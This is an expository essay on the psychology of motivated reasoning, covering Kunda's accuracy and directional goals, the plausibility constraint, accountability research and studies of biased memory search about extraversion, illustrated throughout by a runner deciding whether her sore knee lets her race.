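# Accuracy goals, directional goals and plausibility constraints in motivated reasoning

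## Wanting a conclusion and having to justify it

In motivated reasoning, a wish about the outcome influences the conclusion. Voters, for example, explain away their preferred candidate's weaknesses, and parents maintain that their children are unusually gifted. In *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, Epley and Gilovich (2016) begin from cases like these and add that people reason their way to the beliefs they want rather than simply adopting them, and that the resulting beliefs feel objective to them.

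Researchers still use the terms of a theory that the social psychologist Ziva Kunda set out in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people who want to reach a conclusion look for reasons in a biased way, but adopt it only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable to them. How far a wish can shift a belief therefore depends on how much the person can justify. The facts leave little room for this on many everyday questions, but people can defend very different answers when there are few direct observations and many arguments, as with the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction.

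A runner's knee starts to ache eight days before a marathon. She has trained since winter and wants to believe the knee is sound enough to race on.

### The dispute of the 1970s

Early social psychologists assumed that motives could distort beliefs. Their most familiar evidence was that people credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on bad luck. In the 1970s this view met a damaging objection, which Kunda traces to Miller and Ross in 1975 and to Nisbett and Ross in 1980. People who have usually done well have good grounds to expect success and to treat a failure as a fluke, so their explanations can be accounted for without any wish. Likewise, if the runner's knee has ached before and always recovered, a stranger with no interest in the race might also predict from that history that it will hold up. Her wish and her prior belief both favor that answer, so an experimenter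 who sees only the answer cannot tell which of them produced it.

The critics also appealed to parsimony. Psychologists had independent evidence for ordinary cognitive processes but none for an additional motivational one, so there seemed to be no reason to assume it. By 1982 Tetlock and Levi were arguing that experiments could not settle the dispute, because either side could explain any result. The public argument then died down with the disagreement unresolved, which Molden and Higgins describe in *Motivated Thinking* as an uneasy armistice.

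The role of physiological arousal was hard to explain on the purely cognitive view. In experiments on cognitive dissonance, people freely agree to argue for a position they reject, and afterwards find that position less objectionable. Zanna and Cooper found in 1974 that this change of attitude shrank when people could blame their agitation on something else. Cooper, Zanna and Taves reported in 1978 that it disappeared when participants had taken a tranquilizer. If people were merely inferring their attitudes from their own behavior, a tranquilizer should make no difference.

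A 1982 experiment by Gollwitzer, Earle and Stephan, which Molden and Higgins recount, supports a similar point about success and failure. Participants took an intelligence test, then rode a stationary bicycle hard while the researchers scored the test. One, five or nine minutes after the ride, they learned that they had done well or badly. After one minute they were still aroused but knew that the exercise was the cause, and after nine minutes the arousal had gone. After five minutes they were still aroused but no longer connected it with the exercise, so they took it for a reaction to the result. That group strongly attributed success to ability and failure to bad luck, while the other two groups differed only slightly in how they explained the two outcomes. The length of the wait had nothing to do with participants' intelligence, so prior beliefs can hardly explain the pattern.

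Evidence of this kind showed that motive had an effect, but not how it worked. Kunda thought the controversy had lasted so long partly because researchers had neglected the mechanism, and she was one of several who tried to supply it. Anderson and Slusher (1986) had proposed a two-stage model of how people explain success and failure, in which motive influences which pieces of knowledge a person selects and the selected knowledge then determines the explanation. Kunda extended the idea to reasoning in general. If motive works by steering cognition, motivational and cognitive explanations are no longer rivals. She could also use the parsimony argument against the purely cognitive account, since a single motivational process now covered results for which that account needed a new assumption about prior beliefs each time. Researchers still debate whether prior beliefs explain particular experiments.

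### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda defined motivation broadly, as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task." She distinguished accuracy goals, where people want to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want to reach a particular conclusion. People with an accuracy goal use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, usually with more effort, while people with a directional goal use those they consider most likely to lead to the conclusion they want. Kunda counted both as motivated reasoning, but the term now usually refers to cases in which a directional goal dominates, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*.

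The runner has both goals. She wants to hear that she can race, and she wants to know the truth, because racing on a torn ligament could set her back a year. Hutmacher and colleagues treat the two goals as separate dimensions, so a person can be high on both. They also mention a rival view in which more of one means less of the other.

The effect of stakes, meaning what a person gains or loses if a conclusion is true or believed, depends a good deal on how accuracy and directional goals interact. The economists Bénabou and Tirole describe motivated beliefs as the result of a trade-off, usually implicit, between accuracy and desirability, and they expect such beliefs to respond to what people stand to gain or lose. Kunda suspected that having more to lose from a mistake could make a person more biased, though the trade-off might seem to imply less bias. Someone with a lot to lose by being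 wrong may work harder on the justification and so build a better case for the conclusion she wanted anyway. By Kunda's account, nobody had seriously tried to test this as of 1990.

### From the wish to the conclusion

In Kunda's account, the process may begin with a question. The runner asks herself, "Is my knee all right?" rather than "What state is my knee in?" Her question is directional because it names the answer she hopes for.

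She then searches her memory, and the search favors material that supports a yes. She remembers an ache last March that went away in three days, but she is slower to remember the clubmate who ran on a sore knee and missed a season. She also recalls inferential rules, which are procedures for getting from evidence to a conclusion. She reasons that one painful training run proves nothing because anyone can have a bad day. This rule about small samples is reasonable, but she might not have thought of it after one painless run.

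If she can't recall a belief that supports the conclusion she wants, she can construct a new one from other things she knows. She bought new shoes two weeks ago and knows that shoes can change a runner's stride, so she forms the theory that the new shoes are causing the pain and that the old pair will cure it.

Finally, she combines these pieces into a justification that she thinks would persuade a dispassionate observer. If it holds together, she concludes that she can race. But if her knee swells overnight and she cannot get down the stairs, the memory of last March no longer helps much and the theory about the shoes looks silly. She has to accept the conclusion she did not want.

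An experiment that Klein and Kunda presented in 1989 clearly shows how people build a justification for a conclusion they want. Participants who expected to play a history trivia game watched a man get a perfect score on sample questions. Some expected him to be their partner, and others expected him to be their opponent. The future opponents judged him to be worse at history than the future partners did, though they still rated him above average. They accepted his score but interpreted it differently, rating the average student as better at the task and giving luck a larger role. Kunda stresses that the experimenters had assigned the roles at random and that a role carried no information about the man's ability, which makes it difficult to explain the result by prior beliefs.

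### The plausibility constraint

The plausibility constraint is the limit that the need for a justification puts on motivated reasoning. In Kunda's words, people will believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits." But the reasoner has to persuade only an imagined observer, so the constraint depends on what seems reasonable to the reasoner herself, given what she knows. A physiotherapist with the same knee and the same wish would find the theory about shoes harder to accept, though she might also know better theories.

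The theory's main prediction is that conclusions move toward what a person wants to believe but stay tied to what they already knew. Dissonance experiments fit this prediction fairly well. In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 study, initial attitudes to a boring task were about −0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5. People who were persuaded to describe the task as very enjoyable and exciting later rated it at 1.35, which was higher but still far less positive than their description. Linder, Cooper and Jones found in 1967 that people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech still opposed it, but less than a control group did.

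These results do not prove that searching memory causes the limit. Kunda considered whether the extreme statement might act as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. She thought anchoring alone was an unlikely explanation, because attitudes do not shift when people have no choice about making the same statement. She also acknowledged that a partial shift could be a compromise between wanting a new attitude and wanting to keep the old one.

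Having too little information can also keep people from reaching the conclusion they want. In several studies, people liked a stranger more if they expected to date or work with that person. Omoto and Borgida (1988) found no such increase among White men who expected to date a White woman, but these men had received only sparse information about her, such as her preferences in food and color. Kunda interprets this to mean that the men wanted to like her but had nothing from which to construct a reason. The support for this interpretation is weak, because it rests on a single null result and a comparison across different experiments. If it is right, motivated reasoning would be easiest when people have plenty of information that does not settle the question, since strong contrary evidence also makes a desired conclusion hard to justify.

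### The illusion of objectivity

If the runner noticed that she was consulting only part of what she knows, her justification would stop persuading her, so the theory depends on her not noticing. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from Pyszczynski and Greenberg, whose 1987 paper *Toward an Integration of Cognitive and Motivational Perspectives on Social Inference* developed a closely related model. The runner has weighed her grounds, and they seem to her to have led her to the conclusion. She doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different grounds to mind. If she had been looking for an excuse to drop out, the clubmate's lost season might have come to her first, and she could have built an equally respectable case for staying at home.

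People seem to notice this kind of bias more readily in others. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe a blind spot that leads people to see others as more susceptible than themselves to a range of biases. So the runner's sincerity is poor evidence that her wish has had no effect.

Not everyone has this illusion. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked 122 American adults in one study and 225 in another about factual propositions, such as whether God exists and whether people have free will. Participants endorsed some propositions they thought they lacked evidence for, and felt justified in doing so, if they saw the belief as morally good. In later experiments, participants recognized that moral considerations had influenced their judgment but still rated their reasoning as ideal.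 The runner probably could not justify a bias this way, since wanting to race is hardly a moral reason. But a person who thinks it disloyal to doubt a friend, or irresponsible to play down a danger, may accept a bias openly. For such beliefs, the constraint seems looser than Kunda supposed, because people can find a justification reasonable even if it doesn't rest on evidence alone.

### Kruglanski and the decision to stop

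Kunda built on Arie Kruglanski's distinction between the two kinds of goal, but in Kruglanski's own theory, goals affect when a person stops reasoning. His theory of lay epistemics describes how ordinary people come to think they know things. A person generates hypotheses and checks them against evidence until the process halts, which Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, call "epistemic freezing." The person then becomes less aware of plausible alternatives and conflicting evidence. Fear of being wrong keeps the process going, while the need for a definite answer cuts it short. A person who needs one specific answer stops on reaching it, and otherwise carries on.

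Some direct evidence suggests that goals change how long people keep looking. In an object recognition task reported in *What makes you so sure*, participants generated more alternative hypotheses when their fear of being wrong was high, and fewer when their need for structure was high. The later version of the theory, in *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), centers on the need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge on an issue, whatever that knowledge turns out to be. This need can also make people more open for a while. Molden and Higgins describe mock-trial experiments by Kruglanski and colleagues in which participants with a high need for closure resisted persuasion if they had already read a legal analysis of the case. Without the analysis, they were still looking for a view to settle on, so they wanted a persuasive partner and moved toward that partner's view.

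On the stopping account, two runners with a sore knee, one hoping to race and the other hoping for an excuse not to, would have the same thoughts in the same order but stop at different points. The hopeful runner stops after remembering that the ache went away in March, while the reluctant one goes on to think that this time it hurts on the stairs. Kunda accepted that goals can lengthen or shorten reasoning, but she objected that they can also change its content from the start, so that the reluctant runner never thinks of March.

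A researcher cannot distinguish the two accounts by the final judgment, since both runners reach the conclusion they wanted. The researcher would need to know what came to mind, and in what order. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a related contrast in current research, between changes in the kind of processing and changes in its amount, and point out that both may occur together.

### What if the wish only asks the question?

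Kunda also considered a much weaker role for motive. Perhaps the wish only makes the runner ask whether her knee is all right, and ordinary hypothesis testing then leads her to conclude that it is. People who test a hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it, whether or not they want it to be true. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy. Snyder and Cantor showed its effect in 1979 with participants who read a detailed account of a person's behavior and, days later, judged whether that person suited a job. Some considered a job for an extravert, others a job for an introvert. Each group recalled more facts in favor of the job they had been asked about, and judged the person more suitable for it than the other group did.

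On this view, the coach could undo the runner's bias, or even reverse it, by asking, "Is your knee injured?", because she would then search for signs of injury. A 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff is consistent with this. People's confidence in their answers to general knowledge questions did not change when they had to give reasons for those answers, presumably because they had already thought of some, but it fell when they had to give reasons against them.

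In its strongest form, the hypothesis leaves little that is distinctive about motivated reasoning, because asking "Is what I want true?" would set off the same process as asking "Is what I expect true?" Kunda did not commit to this version. She thought a motivated person might also ask one favorable question after another until something worked, search harder for support, or suppress whatever did not fit. But she conceded that posing the question alone could produce every example she had reviewed.

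### Beliefs, reports and the evidence in 1990

Suppose the runner tells her coach that the knee is fine. She may believe it, or she may be lying to keep her place on the team, in which case her reasoning about the knee could be sound. Kunda's theory is about distorted beliefs, but experimenters mostly collect reports, and a dishonest report can look the same as a report of a distorted belief. Kunda raised this problem for studies in which people listed more memories that fitted a flattering picture of themselves, since they might have been presenting themselves favorably to the experimenter. She thought this was a poor explanation for studies in which such memories also came faster, because people have less deliberate control over how fast they respond.

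Probability judgments are also hard to interpret, because a wish may change what a person takes a probability to mean without changing the estimate. The runner could put her chance of finishing at 60 percent whatever she hopes for, and call that "probably fine" or "pretty risky" depending on her hopes. Kunda found a hint of this in a 1966 study by Arrowood and Ross. Participants who had put different amounts of effort into preparing for a test gave different ratings, on a six-point scale, of how likely they were to have to take it, but did not differ in the percentages they gave. The two measures are not directly comparable, though, because the scale concerned the participants themselves and the percentages concerned people in their situation generally. In a number of older studies, more desirable events did seem more likely to people, but most of these studies recorded only predictions or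 bets. Kunda singled out one, by Irwin and Snodgrass in 1966, in which desirability shifted the probability estimates themselves. It was also the only one in which participants had to work out the probabilities from a series of observations, rather than being given them by the experimenters.

She thought it clear that directional goals affect reasoning, and she called the position that all self-serving biases are purely cognitive "no longer tenable." She was more careful about her own explanation, a biased search of memory. Most of the evidence for it was indirect. People's conclusions had shifted part of the way toward what they wished, and she inferred that they had consulted only some of what they knew. The direct evidence was limited in quantity and breadth, and she wrote that the case for the mechanism was "by no means ironclad." Thirty-five years later, Hutmacher and colleagues still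 find it hard to say which process is at work in a given situation, and they regard the biased evaluation of new information as better established than the selective recall of old information.

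## Accountability experiments and the wish to be accurate

Kunda was more confident about accuracy goals than about her own explanation of directional goals. She called the case for accuracy goals "quite strong" because different investigators had used them to weaken several kinds of error, in different subject areas and by different methods. To create an accuracy goal, an experimenter gives participants more reason to avoid a wrong judgment without making any one conclusion more attractive. Experimenters usually do this by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgments to somebody, which psychologists call accountability. They then check whether a familiar error gets smaller. If the error normally comes from hasty thinking, a smaller error suggests that people thought more carefully.

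A more direct approach is to let people choose how to make a judgment. When McAllister, Mitchell and Beach did this in 1979, participants who expected to defend their judgments to their peers chose more complex and time-consuming strategies. But the experimenters had given them a list of strategies, with the probability that each would be accurate. People without such a list might not think of a better strategy, so most later researchers observed what people did unprompted.

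### Smaller errors

In experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers, Kruglanski and Freund studied three errors: the primacy effect, in which early information counts for more than later information; the influence of ethnic stereotypes on essay grading; and anchoring in probability judgments. All three errors shrank when participants had a reason to fear a mistake, such as expecting to justify their judgments, and grew when participants had to hurry. The effect of hurrying supports the assumption that these errors come from hasty thinking.

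Philip Tetlock found a similar result in 1983 with a simulated murder trial. Participants who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first, so the order of the evidence affected how guilty the defendant seemed. Accountability eliminated this effect and improved participants' memory of the evidence, according to Tetlock and Boettger's (1989) summary of the experiment in *Accountability*.

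A smaller error is only indirect evidence of better judgment, but Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, could check judgments against the truth. They showed participants real people's answers to 16 items of a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to another 16. Participants who knew in advance that they would have to justify their predictions predicted more accurately than those who expected to remain anonymous, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. They also wrote more complex descriptions of the test-takers, which Kunda reports partly explained both improvements.

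### Careful thought or caution?

People who have to defend a judgment may choose a moderate one because it is easier to defend, and this alone could reduce many errors without any better thinking. Tetlock tested this possibility in 1985 with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character or opinions even when their situation accounts for it. In the usual version of the task, participants read an essay on a controversial issue and infer that the writer agrees with it, even if they know that somebody else chose the writer's side. Accountable participants drew less extreme conclusions about a writer who had little choice. Accountability made no such difference when the writer had plenty of choice and the essay was good evidence of an opinion. If accountability had only made participants more cautious, it should have moderated both judgments.

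Later experiments make this result look less general. Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999), in *Judgeability Concerns*, told 80 Belgian students about a person who had been made to write against euthanasia or against closing coal mines. Without seeing the essay, the students rated the writer's real attitude from 1 (totally against) to 13 (totally in favor), and could circle the midpoint, 7, if they felt unable to answer. Those who expected to justify their ratings to a research director gave an average of 5.6, closer to the midpoint than the others' 4.55. In further experiments, where students did receive an essay, accountability eliminated the error only when the background information also had no bearing on the topic, such as a sociological questionnaire in a study about euthanasia.

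Corneille and colleagues think that people express a judgment only as far as they feel entitled to, and that accountability raises the standard for feeling entitled. An essay helps people meet that standard, even if its writer had no choice. This account is much like the plausibility constraint, and it implies that a demanding audience restrains people less when they have plenty of material to cite.

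### Why the instruction has to come first

Tetlock and Kim told a third group about the interview after its members had seen the 16 answers but before they made any predictions. This group did no better than the anonymous one. Kunda reports that in the 1983 and 1985 experiments, too, an instruction given after the evidence had no effect on judgment.

The timing helps explain what accountability does. When they gave their answers, both accountable groups expected to face the same questions, so both had the same reason to want to look sensible. If accountability worked through that wish, it should have worked at either time. Kunda concludes that accountability changes how people first take in the evidence. A juror who has already settled on guilt reads the defense's evidence in that light, and being asked for reasons later does not undo that first reading. Similarly, if the runner knows before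 a training run that a physiotherapist will question her afterwards, she may notice exactly when the knee hurts, but if she finds out only that evening, she has to rely on what she happened to notice.

### Who is listening

In the experiments so far, participants did not know what their audience thought. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) varied whether participants knew this in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants were anonymous, while others expected to justify their opinions to a partner who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Coders rated the complexity of participants' written thoughts from 1 to 7, where 1 means seeing only one side of an issue and 3 means recognizing more than one without connecting them.

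Among participants who wrote down their thoughts before stating their opinions, the anonymous group averaged 1.56 and those facing a partner of unknown views averaged 2.05. The difference is clear but modest, since a score of 2 is still short of really recognizing two sides. Participants who knew their partner's views thought in much the same way as the anonymous group, averaging 1.66 with a liberal partner and 1.76 with a conservative one, and they moved their opinions toward the partner's. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, the anonymous group averaged 4.8, those expecting a liberal about 5.5, and those expecting a conservative about 4.4.

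Tetlock and colleagues had expected this conformity to be an automatic way of avoiding effort. But it appeared only when participants had time to write down their thoughts first, and it shrank considerably when the analysis took those thoughts into account. Participants seem to have tried to see the issues as their partner would and partly persuaded themselves. An audience with known views can therefore give people a directional goal, because they want to reach a conclusion the audience shares. In a simulated meeting with staff of several advertising agencies, reported in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability also sometimes led managers to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

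Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Drawing on their review, O'Brien (2009) writes in *A Recipe for Bias* that people consider evidence more thoroughly and evenhandedly if they know in advance that they will have to justify a decision, if the audience is well informed, and especially if they don't know what the audience thinks. Many real demands for accountability don't meet all of these conditions. An employee usually knows what the boss wants to hear, and an inquiry into a failed decision begins after the decision.

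### When more thought makes judgment worse

Kunda argued that wanting to be accurate reduces an error only if people know a better inferential rule, believe that it is better, and can recall it when they need it. She thought this explained why neither incentives, such as money bonuses, nor appeals to be accurate had removed certain errors. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. Someone who has no method for reconstructing what they knew beforehand will not find one by trying harder. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston also found that asking people to be unbiased had little effect, and that asking them to consider the opposite worked better.

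An accuracy goal may also lead people to use a bad rule more, if they trust it. Tetlock and Boettger showed this with the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens predictions that people would otherwise base on good evidence. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned that he studied 3 hours a week, and the others that he studied 31. Some participants also learned that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated one person for longer than two months. Nearly everyone in a separate group had rated such details as useless for predicting grades. The instructions allowed participants to disregard the information and predict the university's average, about 3.0.

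Tetlock and Boettger measured how far each prediction was from that average. When participants knew only the study hours, the distance was 0.58 points for anonymous participants and 0.62 for accountable ones. Adding the irrelevant details reduced these distances to 0.32 and 0.11, so accountable participants predicted almost what they would have predicted if they had known nothing about Robert. The pattern was very similar when the same participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

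Caution does not explain this, because accountable participants were no more moderate than the anonymous group when they had only the study hours. They were even bolder than that group when the additional details were relevant and pointed the same way, for example when a student who studied 31 hours a week also loved his courses. They seem to have followed a rule of taking everything into account, without asking whether each detail mattered. Their written comments support this. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability and so of poor grades. Another thought he must be superficial because he was cheerful, and a third took his occasional sport as evidence of energy and so of good grades.

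Participants may have assumed that an experimenter would not supply useless details, in which case using them was somewhat reasonable. They were told they could ignore the information, which weakens this objection but may not have overcome the assumption. Either way, people who were trying hard to be right drew reasons from nearly useless information.

### When people also want a particular answer

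The participants in these experiments had little reason to care whether Robert got good grades or whether the defendant was guilty, so the results are a poor guide to the runner, who wants to be right about her knee but also wants to race. Researchers, including Pyszczynski and Greenberg, commonly assumed that a strong accuracy goal would reduce the influence of a directional one. Kunda conjectured the opposite, because people may put the extra effort into better justifying the conclusion they want.

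The runner who fears a torn ligament might spend a whole evening reading about footwear and stride, and go to bed more convinced by her theory about the new shoes than if she had given the question five minutes. Kunda is right if the search stays as selective as it was at the start, because the bias then grows. But the runner could also run out of encouraging memories and remember the clubmate who missed a season, and then the longer search would help her.

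The dilution experiment makes the conjecture more believable, since it shows that effort can produce justifications from very little. Kunda also had some evidence that hard thinking and bias can occur together. In a 1976 study by Berscheid and colleagues, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them and liked them better. Kunda inferred that the participants had both accuracy and directional goals. But the greater attention did not account for the greater liking, which counts slightly against her conjecture, because it implies that the additional effort should add to the bias.

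Testing the idea would require an experiment that varies both goals separately and measures whether a wish shifts people's conclusions further when they also have more reason to be accurate. Kunda thought that studies of how people explain their own successes and failures seemed relevant but were not, because they usually mixed the wish to be accurate with the wish to make a good impression. In a 1974 study by Sieber, students who thought an exam was their real midterm were more overconfident about their answers than students who thought they could take another exam if they did badly. This seemed to show that higher stakes make people more overconfident, but Kunda pointed out that the students with a second chance might have been more motivated, since a good result would earn them an A at once.

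The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues comes closer to combining goals, because half the participants stated their opinions before writing down their thoughts, which gave them a position to defend. Commitment alone did not make their thinking simpler. The anonymous group averaged 1.64 for complexity, about the same as when thoughts came first. But among those who expected to face a partner of unknown views, committed participants averaged only 1.39, compared with 2.05 for those who had not yet taken a position. Expecting this partner made people more self-critical if they were uncommitted, but more one-sided if they had already stated an opinion. This supports Kunda's view that pressure to justify oneself can strengthen a bias, although these participants were under pressure to defend an opinion, which is different from wanting to be right. Kunda also expected a more elaborate justification,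 whereas their thoughts became simpler.

Defending a side can also change what people believe about the evidence. In two experiments, O'Brien asked people to review a homicide file and told them how others would judge their work. In both, participants who expected to be judged on how persuasively they could argue against a suspect found the evidence against that suspect more compelling than other participants did. O'Brien assigned the criteria at random, so prior beliefs cannot explain the difference. A prosecutor with much to lose from a mistake may therefore still misjudge a case if the office mainly rewards winning.

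## Extraversion experiments and the biased search of memory

To test Kunda's account of directional goals, an experimenter has to randomly assign people a wish and then find out what comes to their minds. In 1989, Kunda and Rasyid Sanitioso did this by telling students that a personality trait leads to success. Most students want to succeed, so hearing this gives them a reason to want the trait.

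In the procedure that Kaufmann, Sojo and colleagues describe in *Implicit and explicit Motivated Self-Perception as hypothesis-driven self-construal*, some students read that extraversion, an outgoing and sociable temperament, is linked to academic success, while others read the same about introversion. They tried to explain the finding, then filled in a personality questionnaire presented as unrelated. Those who had read in favor of extraversion rated themselves as more extraverted than the others did. But most of the students were extraverts to begin with, and they still called themselves extraverted after reading in favor of introversion.

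In 1990 Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong repeated the experiment with students chosen for being clearly extraverted or clearly introverted. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted if they had learned that extraversion was the useful trait, but the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. In 1989 Dunning, Story and Tan also found small shifts after a training session that praised either social skills or task skills as the key to success in business. Participants raised their ratings of the skills the session had praised and lowered their ratings of the others, but the largest average change was 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

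Kunda inferred a biased search from the two parts of this result. If students could adopt any self-image they liked, the extraverts and introverts should have ended up with similar ones, so they must have consulted what they knew about themselves. If they had consulted all of it, a report about success should not have changed how they saw themselves. An introvert who searches her memory for parties she enjoyed will see herself as more outgoing, but only somewhat, because she can remember only a few.

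### Which memories came first

Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong also asked students to list memories of things they had done that showed how outgoing or shy they were. Students who had reason to value introversion were more likely to list an introverted memory first, and they listed more introverted memories overall. In another experiment, students who valued introversion were quicker to produce introverted memories, and slower to produce extraverted ones, than those who valued extraversion.

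In these experiments, researchers usually asked people for memories before asking them to describe themselves. The order matters because someone who has just called herself an introvert may look for memories that support that description.

Later experimenters used the same story about success to study what kinds of memories people retrieve. Brunot and Sanitioso (2004), in *Motivational influence on the quality of memories*, found that people recalled more general memories of the favored trait. General memories sum up repeated behavior and influence how people define themselves more than memories of single occasions do. The runner would likewise find "my knee always settles down" more persuasive than "it settled down last March." In Sanitioso's *Motivated self and recall* (2007), when people remembered behavior that fitted the favored trait, they also tended to see it through their own eyes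 rather than an onlooker's.

Nobody can check most of these memories against a record. Sanitioso and Wlodarski's *In Search of Information That Confirms a Desired Self-Perception* (2004) partly solves this problem. The experimenters gave participants made-up feedback about their extraversion and introversion, then gave them a surprise memory test. People who believed that extraversion led to success remembered the extraversion feedback more accurately, and the introversion feedback less accurately, than people who believed the reverse. However, participants received the feedback after learning which trait was useful, so they may have read the welcome parts more attentively rather than searched their memories differently afterwards.

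Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with 127 psychology students, using a summary of a fictional study that linked either introversion or extraversion to professional success. Introverted memories made up 39 percent of the total among students who had read in favor of introversion and 24 percent among the others, a moderate difference that chance would rarely produce. The self-ratings differed less, averaging 5.3 and 4.7 on a ten-point scale of introversion, which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The students also rated themselves before they listed any memories, so this replication supports a link between wanting a trait and recalling memories of it but can't show that the memories came first. Because there was no neutral group, it also can't show whether one story made people feel more introverted, the other made them feel more extraverted, or both.

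### Rival explanations

The students might have been trying to look good to the experimenters. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong tested this by telling some students that a trait helped people succeed as police officers, a career that interested few of them. These students rated the trait as desirable but did not claim to have more of it. If they had only wanted to look good, they should have claimed this trait too.

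The response times also count against self-presentation, as Kunda argued. She considered whether emotion had slowed the unwelcome answers, but replied that emotion would not explain why people listed more memories of one kind. A biased search would explain both the memories and the response times, she argued, while self-presentation would not easily explain the times. This is a reasonable argument because it needs only one explanation, though each rival could still be right about one of the measures. Kaufmann and colleagues added a test whose results would be hard to fake, because students had at most three quarters of a second to respond to each word. Students who had read in favor of introversion associated themselves more strongly with words such as "quiet" than with words such as "sociable." In the other group, the two associations were about equally strong.

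Students could also come to see themselves as more extraverted through inference, without any wish to be so, and the police control does not exclude this explanation. Suppose a student who has always had good grades learns that extraversion leads to good grades. She has some reason to think she is more extraverted than she had believed, and she may then look for examples. If the trait helps only police officers, she can't infer from her grades whether she has it. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because she can still combine what she is told about success with what she already believes about herself.

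Extraverts' attachment to their self-image could also explain why the shift was limited. They may be compromising between the wish to keep that image and the wish for a more successful one. They would not need to recall any memories to do this, so the simplest version of this explanation does not account for the memory results. But Kunda allowed that people might reach the compromise through a biased search of memory. The two explanations would then differ mainly over whether people stop changing their self-view because they are attached to the old one or because they can find no more support for a new one.

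The trivia-game experiment by Klein and Kunda, in which people judged a future partner or opponent, helps with both difficulties. The man's role was assigned at random, so participants could not sensibly infer anything about his knowledge from it. They also had no earlier opinion of him to protect, because they had only just encountered him. Even so, the future opponents rated him above average. They may have held back from rating him lower because they wanted to be fair to him, but not because they were attached to an earlier view.

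The future opponents also constructed new beliefs, rather than just retrieving memories, when they played up luck and the skill of the average student. All the participants had something to gain or lose from the man's ability, so they differed only in whether they wanted him to be skilled. The weak point is that participants may have marked the man down first and found the excuses afterwards, which would produce the same final ratings.

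### Whether the memories do the work

A biased search of memory explains a shift in belief only if the retrieved memories cause the shift. In a 1981 study by Ross, McFarland and Fletcher, people who had come to believe that brushing their teeth was bad for them reported having brushed less often recently than people who had come to believe it was good for them. They may have searched their memories for times they hadn't brushed, or they may have inferred from their new opinion that they couldn't have brushed often. Kunda found the second explanation plausible because the researchers had tried to keep participants from noticing that their opinions had changed. She found it less plausible for a similar study of caffeine, in which the researchers had not taken this precaution.

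People can also describe their own personalities without remembering particular events. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, studied a woman, W.J., whose head injury left her temporarily unable to remember episodes from her life. Her judgments of her own traits during the amnesia were consistent with those she gave after recovering. If self-ratings don't depend on recalled episodes, then retrieving different episodes might not change them much. The study covered only one patient and didn't test whether wanting to have a trait affected her ratings. She may also have relied on general knowledge of the sort that Brunot and Sanitioso studied. Still, her case suggests that the memory search Kunda proposed need not involve recalling particular events.

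Evidence on the same trait directly supports the weaker theory Kunda considered, in which the wish only determines which question people ask themselves. In another study by Sanitioso, people who were asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted material about themselves, and rated themselves as more extraverted, than people who were asked whether they were introverted, although nobody had told them that either trait was useful. Peters and Gawronski (2011), in *Mutual influences between the implicit and explicit self-concepts*, similarly argue that in the success experiments the wish leads people to assert something about themselves, which they then test in a way that favors confirmation, bringing supporting self-knowledge to mind.

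A recent experiment suggests that recalling memories isn't always enough to change how people see themselves. In *Internalization of self-presentation may not generalize to socially undesirable traits*, Ueda and Yamagata (2026) asked 227 Japanese students to prepare to present themselves as introverted, using episodes from their own lives. The researchers defined introversion with words the students found unattractive, rating them 2.78 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. The students' view of their own introversion hardly changed from a measurement seven to ten days earlier. In earlier studies with a more attractive definition, the same kind of preparation had shifted self-ratings, so it seems to matter whether people want to have the trait they are recalling. But these students probably preferred not to be introverted in this sense, and that wish could have canceled an effect that the memories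 would otherwise have had.

The bias may also be weaker when people search external sources rather than memory. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies of consumer choice in which people who already leaned toward a product showed no tendency to look for information in its favor before they chose. Many said they had aimed for a balance of good and bad points. The bias did appear after the choice, so the method could detect it. Perhaps shoppers mainly want to choose well before they buy, and start wanting to believe they chose well only afterward. Because a preference alone did not bias the search in these studies, results about memory do not automatically carry over to reading and research.

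### Too little material, or too much that is ambiguous

If people have to justify a belief, they need something to base the justification on, as Gilovich's 1983 study of sports fans illustrates. Fans whose team had lost generally lost some faith in it. But when the researcher reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game, their faith recovered and they thought their team more likely to win a rematch. The same reminder hardly affected fans of the winning team. The losing fans may already have believed that their team was better, in which case blaming the fluke was partly reasonable. But they do not seem to have kept their faith just because they wanted to.

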